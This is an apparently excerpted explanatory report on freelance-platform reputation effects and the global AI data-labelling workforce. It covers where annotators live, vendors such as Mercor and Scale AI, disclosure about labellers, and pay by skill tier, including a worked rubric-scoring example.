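Among newcomers in the group Pallais hired and reviewed with a short, bland comment, 30% found another job in the next two months, compared with 12% of newcomers in the control group. Their average earnings were $27, not including pay from the experiment, compared with $10 in the control group, counting those who earned nothing. A similar review made no clear difference to workers who already had a job history. This fits the urn model, since one more review changes little for someone who has several. The figures for newcomers may understate the value of a first review, because about 18% of the people Pallais hired never did the task and got no rating.

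The rating seems to have helped more than the hiring itself. During the week of the work, other clients could see that Pallais had hired these workers but not how well they had done, and the workers were no more likely than the control group to get other jobs. Their chances improved as soon as their ratings appeared.

The content of the review also mattered. Pallais made half of the people hired eligible for a detailed comment on their performance. Among workers with four or five stars, a comment that revealed a missed deadline reduced earnings over the next two months by $35 on average, and one that revealed a met deadline raised them by $24. Pallais gave first reviews to workers at random, but their performance affected how much they earned afterwards. The urn model leaves out this important effect because its clients count reviews without reading them.

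To check whether the newcomers had only taken work from others, Pallais compared oDesk's 74 job categories and found that total employment rose in the categories the experiment affected most, relative to the others, while wages fell. So at least some of the extra work was probably new, although Pallais hadn't chosen the categories at random.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the effect of a job history by creating four freelancer profiles in Pakistan, giving two of them a history, and using all four to apply for 703 data-entry and virtual-assistant jobs. The same research team ran all four profiles, so clients were responding to the job history and not to a difference in skill. When the profiles asked for the client's full budget, clients opened 9.5% of the applications from those with a history and 4.6% of those from newcomers. They replied to 5.3% and 3.4% respectively. When the newcomers asked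 for 20% less, clients replied to 5.3% of their applications too, so in this market the discount made up for the lack of a job history.

### Low opening bids

Newcomers can therefore bid low to get a first review. Cui used 2.7 million bids on 83,210 PHP jobs from 2018 to study how far they do this. Because workers ask for more when a job suits them especially well, simply comparing bids with results would be misleading. Cui instead used exchange-rate changes, which alter a worker's dollar bid for reasons unrelated to the job. At a given price, a first good review raised the same worker's chance of winning by 46%, and the first ten raised it by 158%. Workers increased their bids by about 5% after the first good review and by 17% after ten.

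In Cui's model, a worker who thinks ahead chooses

bid = cost + markup − (chance of a review × gain in future earnings from it)

A worker's bid is their cost plus a markup, minus an investment in reputation. The cost is what their time is worth elsewhere, and the markup is what they would add if this were their last job. The investment in reputation is largest for beginners. Cui's typical worker, an Indian programmer from the middle of three ability groups, bids $79 less as a newcomer than with ten good reviews, while the average job pays $210.

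This worker's first review and the experience that comes with it are worth $305 in total. The worker gets $107, and later clients get $198 because they can choose better and hire someone more skilled. After ten good reviews, another is worth $111, and after 50 it is worth $44. The client who hires a newcomer rarely benefits from the $198, since 89% of jobs are between a client and a worker who never work together again, so each client would rather someone else hire the newcomer first.

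Low opening bids spread the work among more workers. Cui simulated a market in which workers ignored the future. At any time, it had 1,327 workers with reviews, compared with 2,012 in the simulation of the actual market, and it filled only 22% as many jobs.

Cui's estimates also suggest that the urn model exaggerates the leader's advantage. In the urn model, a worker who has won ten jobs is eleven times as likely to win the next one as a rival who has won none, whereas in Cui's model ten good reviews make a worker about three times as likely to win. When the advantage grows more slowly than the number of reviews, as it does here, identical workers' shares of the jobs move back towards equality if they stay long enough. But half of the successful workers in Cui's data made their last bid within about 15 months of their first, so the effects of an unlucky start could last for most of a worker's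 time on the platform.

Only 17% of the inexperienced data-entry applicants whom Ahmed and colleagues observed asked for less than the client's budget. The researchers also hired and surveyed 481 newcomers, and 44% agreed that a client might take a low price as a sign of poor work. The experiment with the four profiles shows that this fear is mostly mistaken, but in a simulation, a moderately pessimistic worker needed roughly 200 applications and $290 in fees to learn how clients really respond. Lukac and Grow add that only some people can afford a period of low pay or none, so savings can matter as well as ability and luck.

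### When clients rely more on reputation

Lukac and Grow expected better information about workers to make the outcome fairer. They tested this with an agent-based model, a simulation in which many individuals follow simple rules. In the model, 120 freelancers compete for 200 jobs. Each freelancer has a reputation score that combines their true talent with the number of jobs they have done. Between two and ten freelancers apply for each job, and the client chooses by price and reputation. Clients with little information look mainly at price for simple jobs and mainly at reputation for complex ones, while clients with plenty of information weigh both on every job.

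Giving clients more information made the distribution of jobs more unequal. When clients had the most information, freelancers with high reputations got up to ten times as many jobs as those with low reputations, and between 37% and 41% of all freelancers got none. When clients had the least information, the outcome depended on whether freelancers could see each other's bids (see table).

| | Jobs of high-reputation group relative to low | Freelancers with no job |
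|---|---|---|
| Most information | up to 10 times | 37–41% |
| Least information, sealed bids | just over 3 times | about 28% |
| Least information, open bids | about 1.5 times | about 20% |

Even if the 200 jobs were assigned at random among the 120 freelancers, about 19% of the freelancers would get none. The last row of the table is close to that.

But in this model, "better information" means only that clients begin to use reputation for simple jobs, which cheaper workers with low reputations could otherwise win. Clients learn nothing new about a freelancer's talent. The published formula also puts reputation on a scale from 1 to 100, while a standardised bid usually varies by only a point or two. If the simulation follows that formula, weighting the two equally lets reputation decide nearly every job. Since the reputation score partly reflects true talent, some of the inequality rewards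 people who are better at the work.

Pallais's detailed comments are a more realistic test because they gave clients information they couldn't otherwise get. They raised experienced workers' average earnings over two months to $187, compared with $101 for those given a bland comment, but made little difference to newcomers. Better information can therefore widen the gap between the two groups, although here it did so by helping experienced workers without harming newcomers.

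Braesemann and colleagues measured how much a worker's record matters in different occupations. For each one, they fitted a line of the form

jobs this year = constant + β × jobs in earlier years

The researchers call the slope, β, the experience gradient. When it is steep, people who have already had a lot of work go on to get much more than others. The gradient was steeper in larger and better-paid occupations, especially outside technology. The researchers conclude that experience matters most where competition is strong and workers have few other ways to signal their skills. A programmer can take a test or show code, but a virtual assistant has a harder time proving they are reliable.

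When Lukac and Grow collected bids from a real platform to check their assumptions, however, they found that reputation predicted who won Python programming jobs more strongly than who won typing jobs. Their sample was small, with only 107 jobs collected over two days. They also studied the choice between bidders on one job, whereas the experience gradient concerns a worker's total over a year. Neither result isolates the effect of reputation. A steep gradient could arise simply because some people freelance full time every year and others only occasionally.

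### Telling ability from luck

A record of who won which jobs cannot separate ability from luck, however long it is. Suppose that reviews have no influence at all, and that A wins each job with a fixed probability p that reflects A's ability relative to B's. If p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of a particular order in which A wins k of n jobs is

∫₀¹ pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dp = k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

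This is exactly the formula for the urn, where A and B are identical. The same lopsided record therefore fits talent and luck equally well as explanations.

Ratings don't help clients much, because most ratings are excellent. About 80% of those in Cui's data are five stars. Before Pallais's experiment, 64% of low-wage data-entry workers on oDesk had a rating of exactly five. Pallais's own ratings followed a similar distribution, so many five-star workers were in the bottom third for speed, accuracy or both. Cui estimates that a newcomer from the middle ability group has an 81% chance of earning five stars. One five-star review raises a client's estimate of that chance to only 83%, and ten in a row raise it to 91%. A single lower rating cuts it to 73%, so ratings help clients more with avoiding bad workers than with finding the best ones.

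Ratings can even be lower for more able workers. Clients in Cui's model would pay most for newcomers from the top ability group, but workers in that group have only a 71% chance of earning five stars on average, compared with 85% in the bottom group. This is probably because clients judge work against their expectations, and they expect more from workers who charge more.

Workers who get jobs by luck can also become more able, because they learn on the job. Cui estimates that clients would pay 22 to 24 percentage points more for a worker with five good reviews than for the same worker with none, and attributes a little over half of this premium to skills gained through experience. Cui bases this on the finding that even a bad review raises a worker's chance of winning a job, which suggests that the worker learned something. But Freelancer.com's default ranking also takes experience into account,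 so a worker with one bad review may win more often because clients see the bid sooner. In that case, Cui's estimate overstates the effect of learning.

Ability is better measured without relying on clients. Ahmed and colleagues gave their 481 newcomers the same data-entry task and scored them on accuracy, speed and attention to instructions. The scores varied widely, although the newcomers had been registered on the platform for 19 months on average and none had completed more than one job. Clients had evidently overlooked some capable people. The newcomers also judged their own ability poorly, and fewer than 3% correctly identified which quarter of the group they were in on all three measures.

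Testing the busiest workers in the same way would show whether they are better than newcomers now, but not whether they were better when they started. To find that out, a researcher would have to test everyone on arrival, hand out first jobs at random, and follow them for a year or two. Ability would be the better explanation if the early test scores predicted who became busy, and luck would be the better one if getting a first job did. A data vendor could run this experiment more easily than a marketplace, because it decides who gets each task and can give the same items to new and established annotators. It would also learn whether it has been creating cumulative advantage by offering new projects first to people who worked on the last one.

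## In which countries is AI labelling and feedback work done?

Nobody has a reliable count of AI data workers by country. Data vendors choose which countries to recruit in and who gets each task, and they rarely publish how the work is distributed. News reports, surveys and a few research papers show where some workers live, but a report of labelling in Nairobi can't show whether Kenya does 1% or 20% of the world's labelling.

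The sociologist Antonio Casilli interviewed "click workers" from 30 countries for a book and found that most labellers live in low-wage countries. The work is also spreading in the United States and Europe, where pay is much higher, according to *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an article by the news agency AFP published in Dawn.

### Where the workers are

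Ephantus Kanyugi, who has labelled images in Kenya since 2018, told AFP he has spent whole days outlining the wounds of dead people in crime-scene photographs. Such images can be used to train a model to write autopsy reports. Kanyugi is vice-president of the Data Labelers Association, a Nairobi group with 800 members. This is good evidence that Kenyans do labelling work, but the membership figure doesn't show how large the workforce is, because nobody knows what share of labellers has joined.

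Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan living in Medellín, Colombia, labels data from home for five platforms at 5 to 25 US cents a task. This work would be counted in Venezuela by nationality but in Colombia by residence. Few sources distinguish between nationality and residence.

The Washington Post reported in 2023 that at least 10,000 people in the Philippines worked on Remotasks, a labelling site owned by the vendor Scale AI. Some marked pedestrians in street scenes for self-driving cars, and others edited text for language models. The figure excludes people working for other vendors and may have changed since then.

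Data workers in Madagascar work mainly for French clients. *The problem with annotation* (Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli, 2023) traces labelling jobs from French AI companies to outsourcing firms on the island. Its interviews explain well how the two countries became connected, but they don't show how much of France's labelling is done there.

Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) estimates that the industry gave nearly 200,000 people in the United States a way to earn money in 2024, in addition to 9,000 full-time jobs. The consultancy tried to count each person only once, even if they worked for several platforms. The headcount is uncertain because it combines Scale AI's data with the consultancy's own estimate of the American market, which ranges from $2.7 billion to $5.0 billion. Scale AI hosts the report on its website and has an interest in the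 industry looking valuable.

The same estimates put the United States' share of world market revenue at about a third. Oxford Economics attributes this share to the country's lead in AI research, investment and infrastructure, which does not imply that Americans do a third of the work. The size of the world market is also uncertain. Oxford Economics puts it at $8.2 billion to $15.1 billion in 2024, while AFP quotes $3.8 billion from another consultancy, Grand View Research.

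The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union, has collected testimony from North American data workers about their jobs. One worker rates search quality for Google products at the vendor Telus, and another evaluates AI writing for the contractor GlobalLogic.

India may well do more data work than any of these countries, but the evidence is thin. The vendor iMerit, which specialises in labelling medical images, does much of its work there. India also leads the international freelance marketplaces, but these cover software and design as well as data work. Their clients also choose workers one at a time, and a vendor that recruits thousands of people at once may choose differently.

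China has its own labelling industry. In 2024 its National Data Administration selected seven cities, including Chengdu, Hefei and Datong, as bases for data labelling. The government has therefore helped decide where the work clusters, whereas elsewhere companies usually decide. The centres probably handle mostly Chinese-language material and images for Chinese developers, who have little reason to send simple labelling abroad.

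Those developers do buy other data abroad. The six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes report summarised in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). The money doesn't necessarily reach American workers, because these firms recruit in many countries.

### What sends work to a country

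For many tasks, workers must first know the right language. OpenAI's researchers ran a language classifier over the data for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. It labelled about 96% of the instructions as English, and the researchers thought the true share might be 99% or more (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Kraft, Simon and Schimmler found that 29 of 30 widely used benchmarks for testing models were only in English (*Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, 2025). Demand for English favours Kenya, the Philippines, India and the United States, while demand for French favours Madagascar.

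But people take their languages with them when they move. Outlier, another Scale AI platform, has advertised for experts in Malay and for programmers who can work in Spanish, and a Malay speaker in London could do the Malay work as well as one in Kuala Lumpur. Oxford Economics surveyed 914 Outlier annotators in the United States and found that 35% spoke more than one language besides their main one. A vendor that needs speakers of an uncommon language may therefore find them among migrants in a country where it already recruits.

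Wages affect where a task is done most when people in many countries can do it. Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage in each country where it operates. That still allows it to pay much less for the same task in Nairobi than in California. The geography of freelance work shows that low wages alone don't attract work, because workers also need schooling and a good internet connection.

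An existing outsourcing industry makes it much easier to use that cheap labour. Firms in Madagascar already answered calls and processed documents for French companies, so they had offices, supervisors, internet connections and French-speaking staff when AI companies began to look for annotators. The Philippines has a similar advantage in English because of its call-centre industry. A client can hire one such firm and leave the recruitment to it, which is simpler than recruiting several hundred people itself in an unfamiliar country.

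Payment systems can exclude qualified people. For years, on its microtask site Mechanical Turk, Amazon paid cash only to workers in the United States and India, and most others had to accept gift cards. Half of the benchmarks that Kraft and colleagues examined used Mechanical Turk workers. Amazon's payment methods may therefore have influenced who wrote and checked many standard tests of language models, although researchers could also limit a task to certain countries.

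Anthropic used only labellers in the United States for the feedback data it published in 2022, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what AI developers have disclosed about their training. The company mainly hired Mechanical Turk workers who held the site's "master" qualification, and later added people from Upwork. Unlike the other influences, a country requirement is absolute. A worker in Manila can make up for a mediocre connection or a weak résumé by charging less, but a lower price doesn't help if the job is open only to people in the United States.

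Clients' security terms can have a similar effect, though they are seldom public. Scale AI's clients include the US Defense Department, and military work often restricts who may see the material, so some of it probably has to be done by Americans. A security failure can also stop work on a project wherever the workers live. Meta paused its projects with Mercor after an attack on the vendor's software supply chain in March 2026 and had not resumed them by late July, according to Zhidongxi.

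### How quickly a country can lose the work

In March 2024, Scale AI abruptly closed Remotasks to workers in Kenya and several other countries, the news site Rest of World reported. A closure like this applies to a whole country, so it cuts off workers however careful they are. It also complicates the evidence about Kenya. For example, Kanyugi's complaints to AFP in 2025 about pay on Remotasks may largely describe work from before the closure.

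One such decision can raise concentration substantially, even if no workers become more skilled, cheaper or better connected. Suppose a vendor divides its work equally among five countries, so that the Herfindahl index across countries is 5 × 0.20² = 0.20. If it leaves two of them and divides the same work equally among the other three, the index rises to 3 × (1/3)² = 0.33.

On a freelance marketplace, the same shift would take thousands of separate decisions. If one client stops hiring Kenyans, others can continue, and they can still see Kenyan workers' reviews. Braesemann and colleagues found that the geography of one large marketplace changed little between 2013 and 2020. Data work depends on far fewer decision-makers, so its geography can probably change much faster. An estimate that was accurate in 2023 may be badly out of date by 2026.

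Skills and infrastructure limit where the work can go next. After Remotasks left Kenya, the country still had internet connections, educated English speakers and experienced labellers, and another vendor could recruit these workers quickly. The Data Labelers Association was still active nineteen months later and was preparing a code of conduct for the major platforms. A vendor can start accepting applications from a new country within a day, but it will have more difficulty staffing tasks that need scarce knowledge, such as cardiology, if universities there have trained few specialists.

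Simple labelling should therefore be the easiest work to move between countries, and expert evaluation the hardest. If a hundred thousand people in each of ten countries can draw boxes around pedestrians, a vendor can easily stop hiring in any one of them. But a vendor that needs specialists in a branch of American tax law has to recruit in the United States if most of the available ones live there, whatever they charge.

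### A small number of vendors and buyers

Oxford Economics describes the labelling market as highly competitive, but names only seven main customers for the part that serves generative AI: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI and xAI. More than seven vendors compete for this work, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor, Handshake AI, Appen, Labelbox and specialists in fields such as medicine and law. No public source gives each vendor's market share, so a Herfindahl index can't be calculated.

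Some vendors are large. Zhidongxi reports that Mercor earned $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. Foundation-model companies, its main customers, paid roughly $560 million of this. That is more than the six largest Chinese labs reportedly spend with all American labelling firms in a year, if the two figures cover the same kinds of services.

In November 2026 Mercor announced a further $750 million of investment, at a valuation of $20 billion. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), explains that frontier labs and ordinary companies draw on the same network of experts. Foody presents this as an advantage, because Mercor can apply what it learns from one group to the other. The disadvantage is that a single recruiting rule can affect many customers at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all among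 Mercor's main clients, so if Mercor stopped hiring in a country, all three could lose annotators there without making any decision themselves.

Buying from several vendors protects a developer if one fails, but it may add fewer new people than it seems to, because competing vendors can draw on the same pool of workers. Fuentes, a labeller, works for five platforms, so a developer that bought from all five could receive the same person's labels five times. A developer that sees only anonymous identifiers can't easily detect the overlap.

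Meta took a $14 billion stake in Scale AI, whose clients include OpenAI and Microsoft, and hired Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang to lead Meta's AI work. A developer may hesitate to show unreleased models to a vendor partly owned by a rival. If it switches vendors, the work may also move to other countries.

According to Zhidongxi, Mercor forecasts that foundation-model companies' share of its revenue will fall below a third by 2030, as it sells more to start-ups and large businesses. Its workers would then have more final customers, but would still reach them only through Mercor. Mercor gave this forecast to investors while it was raising money.

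Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win more clients, including Chinese AI developers, according to two unnamed people cited in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The plan isn't evidence that Mercor intends to recruit more annotators in Asia, since its purpose is to find customers. More Chinese clients would probably increase Mercor's demand for Chinese speakers, but they could live in Singapore, Taiwan or Canada.

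Politics could interfere with the plan. *Billionaires of the AI market fall out over Mercor*, an article by Kulikova for the Russian business site RB.RU, reports that the founders of Scale AI and a smaller rival, Micro1, criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive rejected the accusation that the company was helping those clients copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The critics' companies compete with Mercor, so they may have commercial reasons to object. If American customers share their concerns, they could demand separate teams for Chinese projects or tighter rules about where annotators live.

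### What developers disclose about their labellers

AI developers know more than anyone else about where their data comes from, and they used to publish more of this information. OpenAI hired and trained its own labellers for an early project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and sent them an optional, anonymous survey. The labellers came from a range of countries but were more likely to be White and American; 30% were Filipino.

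Two years later, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI. It chose them partly for how often they agreed with its own researchers about which answers were better and which text was sensitive, with a flexible minimum of 75%. Nineteen labellers answered a voluntary survey. The published percentages for nationality fit 18 answers, which would be:

| Nationality | Labellers |
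|---|---|
| Filipino | 4 |
| Bangladeshi | 4 |
| American | 3 |
| Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan, Zimbabwean | 1 each |

Fewer than half of the labellers are in this table, so Americans could have made up anywhere from about 8% of the team (if none of the other 22 was American) to about 63% (if all of them were). The survey also doesn't show how much work each person did, so the three Americans in the table could have made a tenth of the comparisons or half of them.

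The table also doesn't show where anyone lived. Chalkidis describes these labellers as based mainly in South-East Asia (53%) and the United States (17%), but the 53% comes from the survey's question about ethnicity and the 17% from its question about nationality. The 53% is about ten people, although only four labellers gave a nationality from that region. The published list of ethnicities has no South Asian category, so some of the Bangladeshis probably chose "Southeast Asian" as the nearest option. Mistakes like this are easy to make when a developer publishes nationality and ethnicity but not residence.

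The labellers for Anthropic's 2022 data, by contrast, all lived in the United States, and 68% were White. The other company was training models for similar purposes at about the same time, but its labellers came from at least ten nationalities, so neither group can be taken as typical of the industry.

Later documents are much less specific. For Claude 3, released in 2024, Anthropic wrote that it works with several data work platforms, which are responsible for engaging and managing the workers. The tasks include choosing preferred answers, evaluating outputs and testing models for safety problems. The 2025 document for Claude 4 has a similar statement. Chalkidis found nothing further about annotators in OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and its successors. For its first Gemini model, Google wrote that it considered diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation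 and evaluation initiatives", but it did not explain whether these included the feedback used in training.

Part of the change may come from how companies now buy the work. A developer that recruits 40 people can survey them, but one that hires several vendors may not know where the annotators live. The developer could still require each vendor to report totals by country, which wouldn't identify anyone. Commercial secrecy is probably another reason, since rivals could use the location of a lab's annotators to guess at its costs and the languages it is working on.

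### What research papers disclose

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers from the main conferences and journals of the Association for Computational Linguistics from 2018 to 2025. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the computer analysis of language.) They found candidate papers by searching titles and abstracts for 34 terms such as "human evaluation", then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract 26 kinds of information about each task.

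The researchers first checked the method on 72 tasks that people had coded by hand. The model's agreement with the final human answers was 0.606 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people coding independently reached 0.585. The model was therefore about as reliable as a person, but people also disagreed with each other because many papers describe their annotators vaguely.

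| Information about the annotators or their task | Share of tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training for the task | 18.7% |
| Country of residence | 13.9% |
| Nationality | 2.2% |

The last two percentages combine the audit's separate counts for 2018–2021 and 2022–2025. Residence appears for 91 of 766 tasks (11.9%) in the first period and 280 of 1,901 (14.7%) in the second, a rise that could be due to chance.

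The 13.9% figure for papers that report residence may be too high. The coding rules accepted indirect clues, so a mention of staff at an American university counted as reporting residence. The search terms also favoured papers that emphasise human annotation, which probably describe it more fully than others. Residence was one of the harder items to code, and two people agreed on it only slightly better than chance (alpha 0.336). The exact figure is therefore unreliable, but the conclusion that most papers omit residence is much safer.

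The high figure for recruitment is of limited use for locating workers, because it can include tasks for which researchers reported only that they used "crowdworkers", who could live in the United States or India. Workers' language proficiency would narrow the possibilities, but researchers don't report it for three-quarters of tasks.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues also found that studies using people to evaluate models more often left out details of recruitment, pay, training and quality checks than studies using people to build datasets. This gap lasted throughout the period, even as the number of evaluation tasks in the sample rose from 380 in the first four years to 1,043 in the next four. When a paper concludes from human ratings that one model is better than another, readers often can't tell who gave the ratings.

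In 2022, the Association introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data and annotators. Reporting was already improving, and it improved more slowly afterwards. The audit can't show what would have happened without the checklist, but it found no evidence of a large immediate benefit.

These figures describe academic research better than commercial AI training. The share of tasks that used crowdsourcing fell from 46.7% in the first period to 25.0% in the second, while the share done by other specified groups, such as students, experts and hired assistants, rose from 32.2% to 53.1%. A university that asks its own students to rate answers draws on people in different places from a vendor with thousands of contractors.

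Researchers can report labellers' locations briefly and without identifying anyone. The audit reproduces an example from Haber and colleagues (2023), who hired 14 people on Upwork to label online attacks. Eleven were Indonesian, two were Malaysian and one preferred not to say, and all lived mainly in their country of nationality.

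## How is AI training work divided by skill and pay?

Vendors pay data workers very different rates depending on what they know. In late 2026 the workforce falls roughly into five skill tiers: general annotators, people hired for a language they speak, graduates in a subject, programmers, and licensed professionals such as lawyers and doctors. Vendors have no common definition of the tiers, and even general work can call for some education. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, the science writer Horgan (2026) quotes an emailed invitation from Mercor to join its network of "generalists", who write prompts and reference answers, grade a model's output and point out where it is confidently wrong. Mercor asks for no particular credential but wants generalists to have a professional or academic background in some field.

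| Worker | Pay per hour | Date | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video tagger | $21, later $16 | November 2025 | Worker's account |
| Generalist | $40–$70 | November 2026 | Recruiting email |
| Geophysicist | $80–$90 | December 2026 | Advertisement |
| Software engineer | up to $120 | October 2026 | Advertisement |
| Condensed-matter physicist | $170 | October 2026 | Advertisement |
| Civil rights attorney | up to $400 | October 2026 | Advertisement |

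The October figures come from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. The geophysicist's pay comes from *Geophysics Expert*, a copy of a Mercor listing on the job board AITraining.jobs. The video tagger Dzieza interviewed is an experienced graphic designer, so the rate depends on the task rather than the person's qualifications.

High pay doesn't require a licence. Mercor has paid poets $150 an hour, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, and Horgan mentions that Handshake AI offered a mathematician $185 to $400. In late 2025 Surge AI offered start-up chief executives and venture capitalists up to $1,000 for their expertise, according to a report summarised in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. The table has no row for language specialists because their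 pay depends on how many speakers of the language a vendor can find, so a single rate would mislead.

Advertisements often give the top of a pay range. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* puts the median at $50 across 3,262 advertised rates on 5 December 2026, and typical pay at $35 to $150. Each advertised rate counts equally, whether the job is for one cardiologist or 5,000 video taggers, so the median worker probably earns less than $50.

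Pay also depends on the platform. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares platforms' median advertised rates for roles open to US residents. In a typical category of work, the best-paying platform's rate was 4.35 times the worst-paying one's. In the category for law, medicine and finance, it was 12.5 times as high, with $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Some of this gap probably reflects different jobs, since the category also includes a geophysicist role at Mercor.

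Earnings can differ even more than rates, because some people get much more work than others. In an example from EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026), a radiologist earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

### Pay in different countries

There is little evidence on what the same AI training task pays in different countries. The closest comparison is freelance marketplaces, where Brinatti and colleagues found a wide pay gap between rich and poor countries, even among similar freelancers. Simple labelling may follow this pattern, since Scale AI compares its rates with each country's minimum wage.

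Pay for expert work may vary less between countries than pay for general annotation. Mercor advertised a geophysics job at $80 to $90 to people in most countries, so a geophysicist in Lima could earn nearly as much as one in Houston. But this is a single listing, and it can't establish whether such offers are common enough to narrow the differences in experts' pay.

Competition from abroad can still hold down pay in rich countries. Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm is suing Mercor, told Dzieza that Uber drivers must be in the city where they work and can press for regulation there. If data workers pressed for regulation, a vendor could recruit somewhere cheaper.

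### Why demand moved towards experts

White-collar data work became more common throughout 2026, according to *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026). PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British data-work platform.

General models can already do much of the easy labelling. In Kunilovskaya and colleagues' audit, Gemini coded the research papers about as reliably as a second person did. A developer can have a model label everything and pay people to check only the items it labels with low confidence. If the model handles 95% of 100,000 images, people label only the remaining 5,000, which are the difficult ones.

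Developers also want models that can do open-ended professional work, so they need people who can tell a good answer from a merely plausible one. They need lawyers, for example, to notice when a chatbot relies on a repealed statute, though people without legal training can tell when it is rude.

Routine work continues on a large scale. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, cites an internal document showing that OpenAI projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. On one project, hundreds of people read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, partly on whether they flatter the user. Expert work has clearly grown, but that growth doesn't show that the number of general annotators has fallen.

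Sama, which used to label data for Meta and OpenAI, is liquidating. Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reports that the company blamed lawsuits, so its closure isn't good evidence that labelling is being automated.

### From a prompt to its scoring criteria

Dzieza interviewed a retail expert whose job was to find tasks that a model would fail. She asked models to build inventory-management dashboards, which show a shop's manager what is in stock. Finding failures takes time because they are hard to predict. A model that can answer advanced physics questions may still give a passenger a route that changes between train lines that don't connect.

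After a model fails, an expert writes the answer it should have given, which vendors call a golden output, and a rubric for scoring other attempts. Some projects also pay the expert to write a reasoning trace, which explains every step towards the answer in the style of a chatbot's internal monologue.

Each criterion has to be narrow enough for another person, or another model, to mark it yes or no. A simple rubric for a stock dashboard might look like this:

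| Criterion | Weight | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates how many days each item's stock will last | 5 | Yes |
| Flags every item that will run out before the next delivery | 4 | No |
| Uses the sales period given in the prompt | 2 | Yes |
| Leaves out discontinued items | 1 | Yes |

The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

score = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ = (5 + 2 + 1) / 12 = 67%

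where wᵢ is a criterion's weight and cᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Choosing the criteria and weights is where the retail knowledge comes in. A programmer might give the most weight to a tidy layout, but a shop manager knows that a missed delivery costs more.

Developers will pay well for a rubric because they can use it many times. Suppose an expert spends eight hours writing one at $60 an hour, which costs $480, and the model then produces 2,000 answers in training. If the expert took ten minutes to grade each answer, the grading would take 333 hours and cost $20,000. With the rubric, a second model can grade them for the price of the computing, though it will repeat any mistake in the rubric across all 2,000 answers.

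Some projects start by creating an imaginary workplace, which Mercor calls world-building. Groups of consultants, bankers or lawyers act as a team in their own profession. They get email accounts, calendars and chat apps, and write a hundred or more documents for a project such as a mining company's plan to enter the data-centre business. Another team then looks for tasks in this workplace that the model fails, and writes the golden outputs and rubrics. Dzieza mentions a team called Management Consulting World No. 133, which suggests there may be many such teams.

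### Mercor's business

Mercor, founded in 2023, first recruited overseas engineers for technology companies. Dzieza reports that it changed direction because so many AI developers asked it for professionals who could produce training data. Its AI interviewer suited the new business because each additional interview costs a vendor very little, so the vendor can assess far more people than it will hire.

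Mercor advertises a network of more than five million experts, but only about 30,000 people, or about 0.6% of the network, work on the platform in a given week. Most people who sign up to the freelance marketplaces are also not working at any one time.

The company's figures also allow a rough estimate of weekly earnings. In late 2025 Mercor's contractors earned $85 an hour on average and shared more than $1.5 million a day, according to Data Phoenix. Divided equally among 30,000 people, that is about $350 each a week, or four hours' work. By August 2026 The Star put the payments at more than $4 million a day, which is about $930 each a week, or 11 hours' work if the average rate hadn't changed. Contractors could therefore average $85 an hour and still earn a modest income. Mercor's reported revenue for the first half of 2026 was too low to cover $4 million a day throughout that period, so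 either payments rose during the year or the company counts its revenue after paying contractors.

Mercor can stop a project at any time. Katya's first project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. Workers on the Meta project that closed in November 2025 had expected it to last until the end of the year. Mercor then invited them to do the same job under another name for $16 an hour instead of $21. The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states, but people there kept working because they needed the money.

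Interruptions in AI training work come partly from how developers build models. A developer that finds its model weak in chemistry asks a vendor for chemists. They produce a batch of data, and the project pauses while the developer checks whether the model has improved. The developer may then ask for only organic chemists, or for biologists. Specialists can therefore have less regular work than general annotators, who can move to the next project while a chemist may have to wait for another one in chemistry.

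Hourly rates can also overstate what people earn per hour worked. Mercor cut the retail expert's target time per task from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. Another contractor, afraid of losing the job, turned off the time-tracking software and finished tasks unpaid. At a rate of $50 an hour, someone who spends eight hours on a task but is paid for three and a half earns about $22 an hour.

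### Does expertise protect workers?

Expertise helps people get into better-paid projects, but it doesn't guarantee steady work. Dzieza met a playwright who made $10,000 a month. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, however, was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026, according to an account quoted by Longreads.

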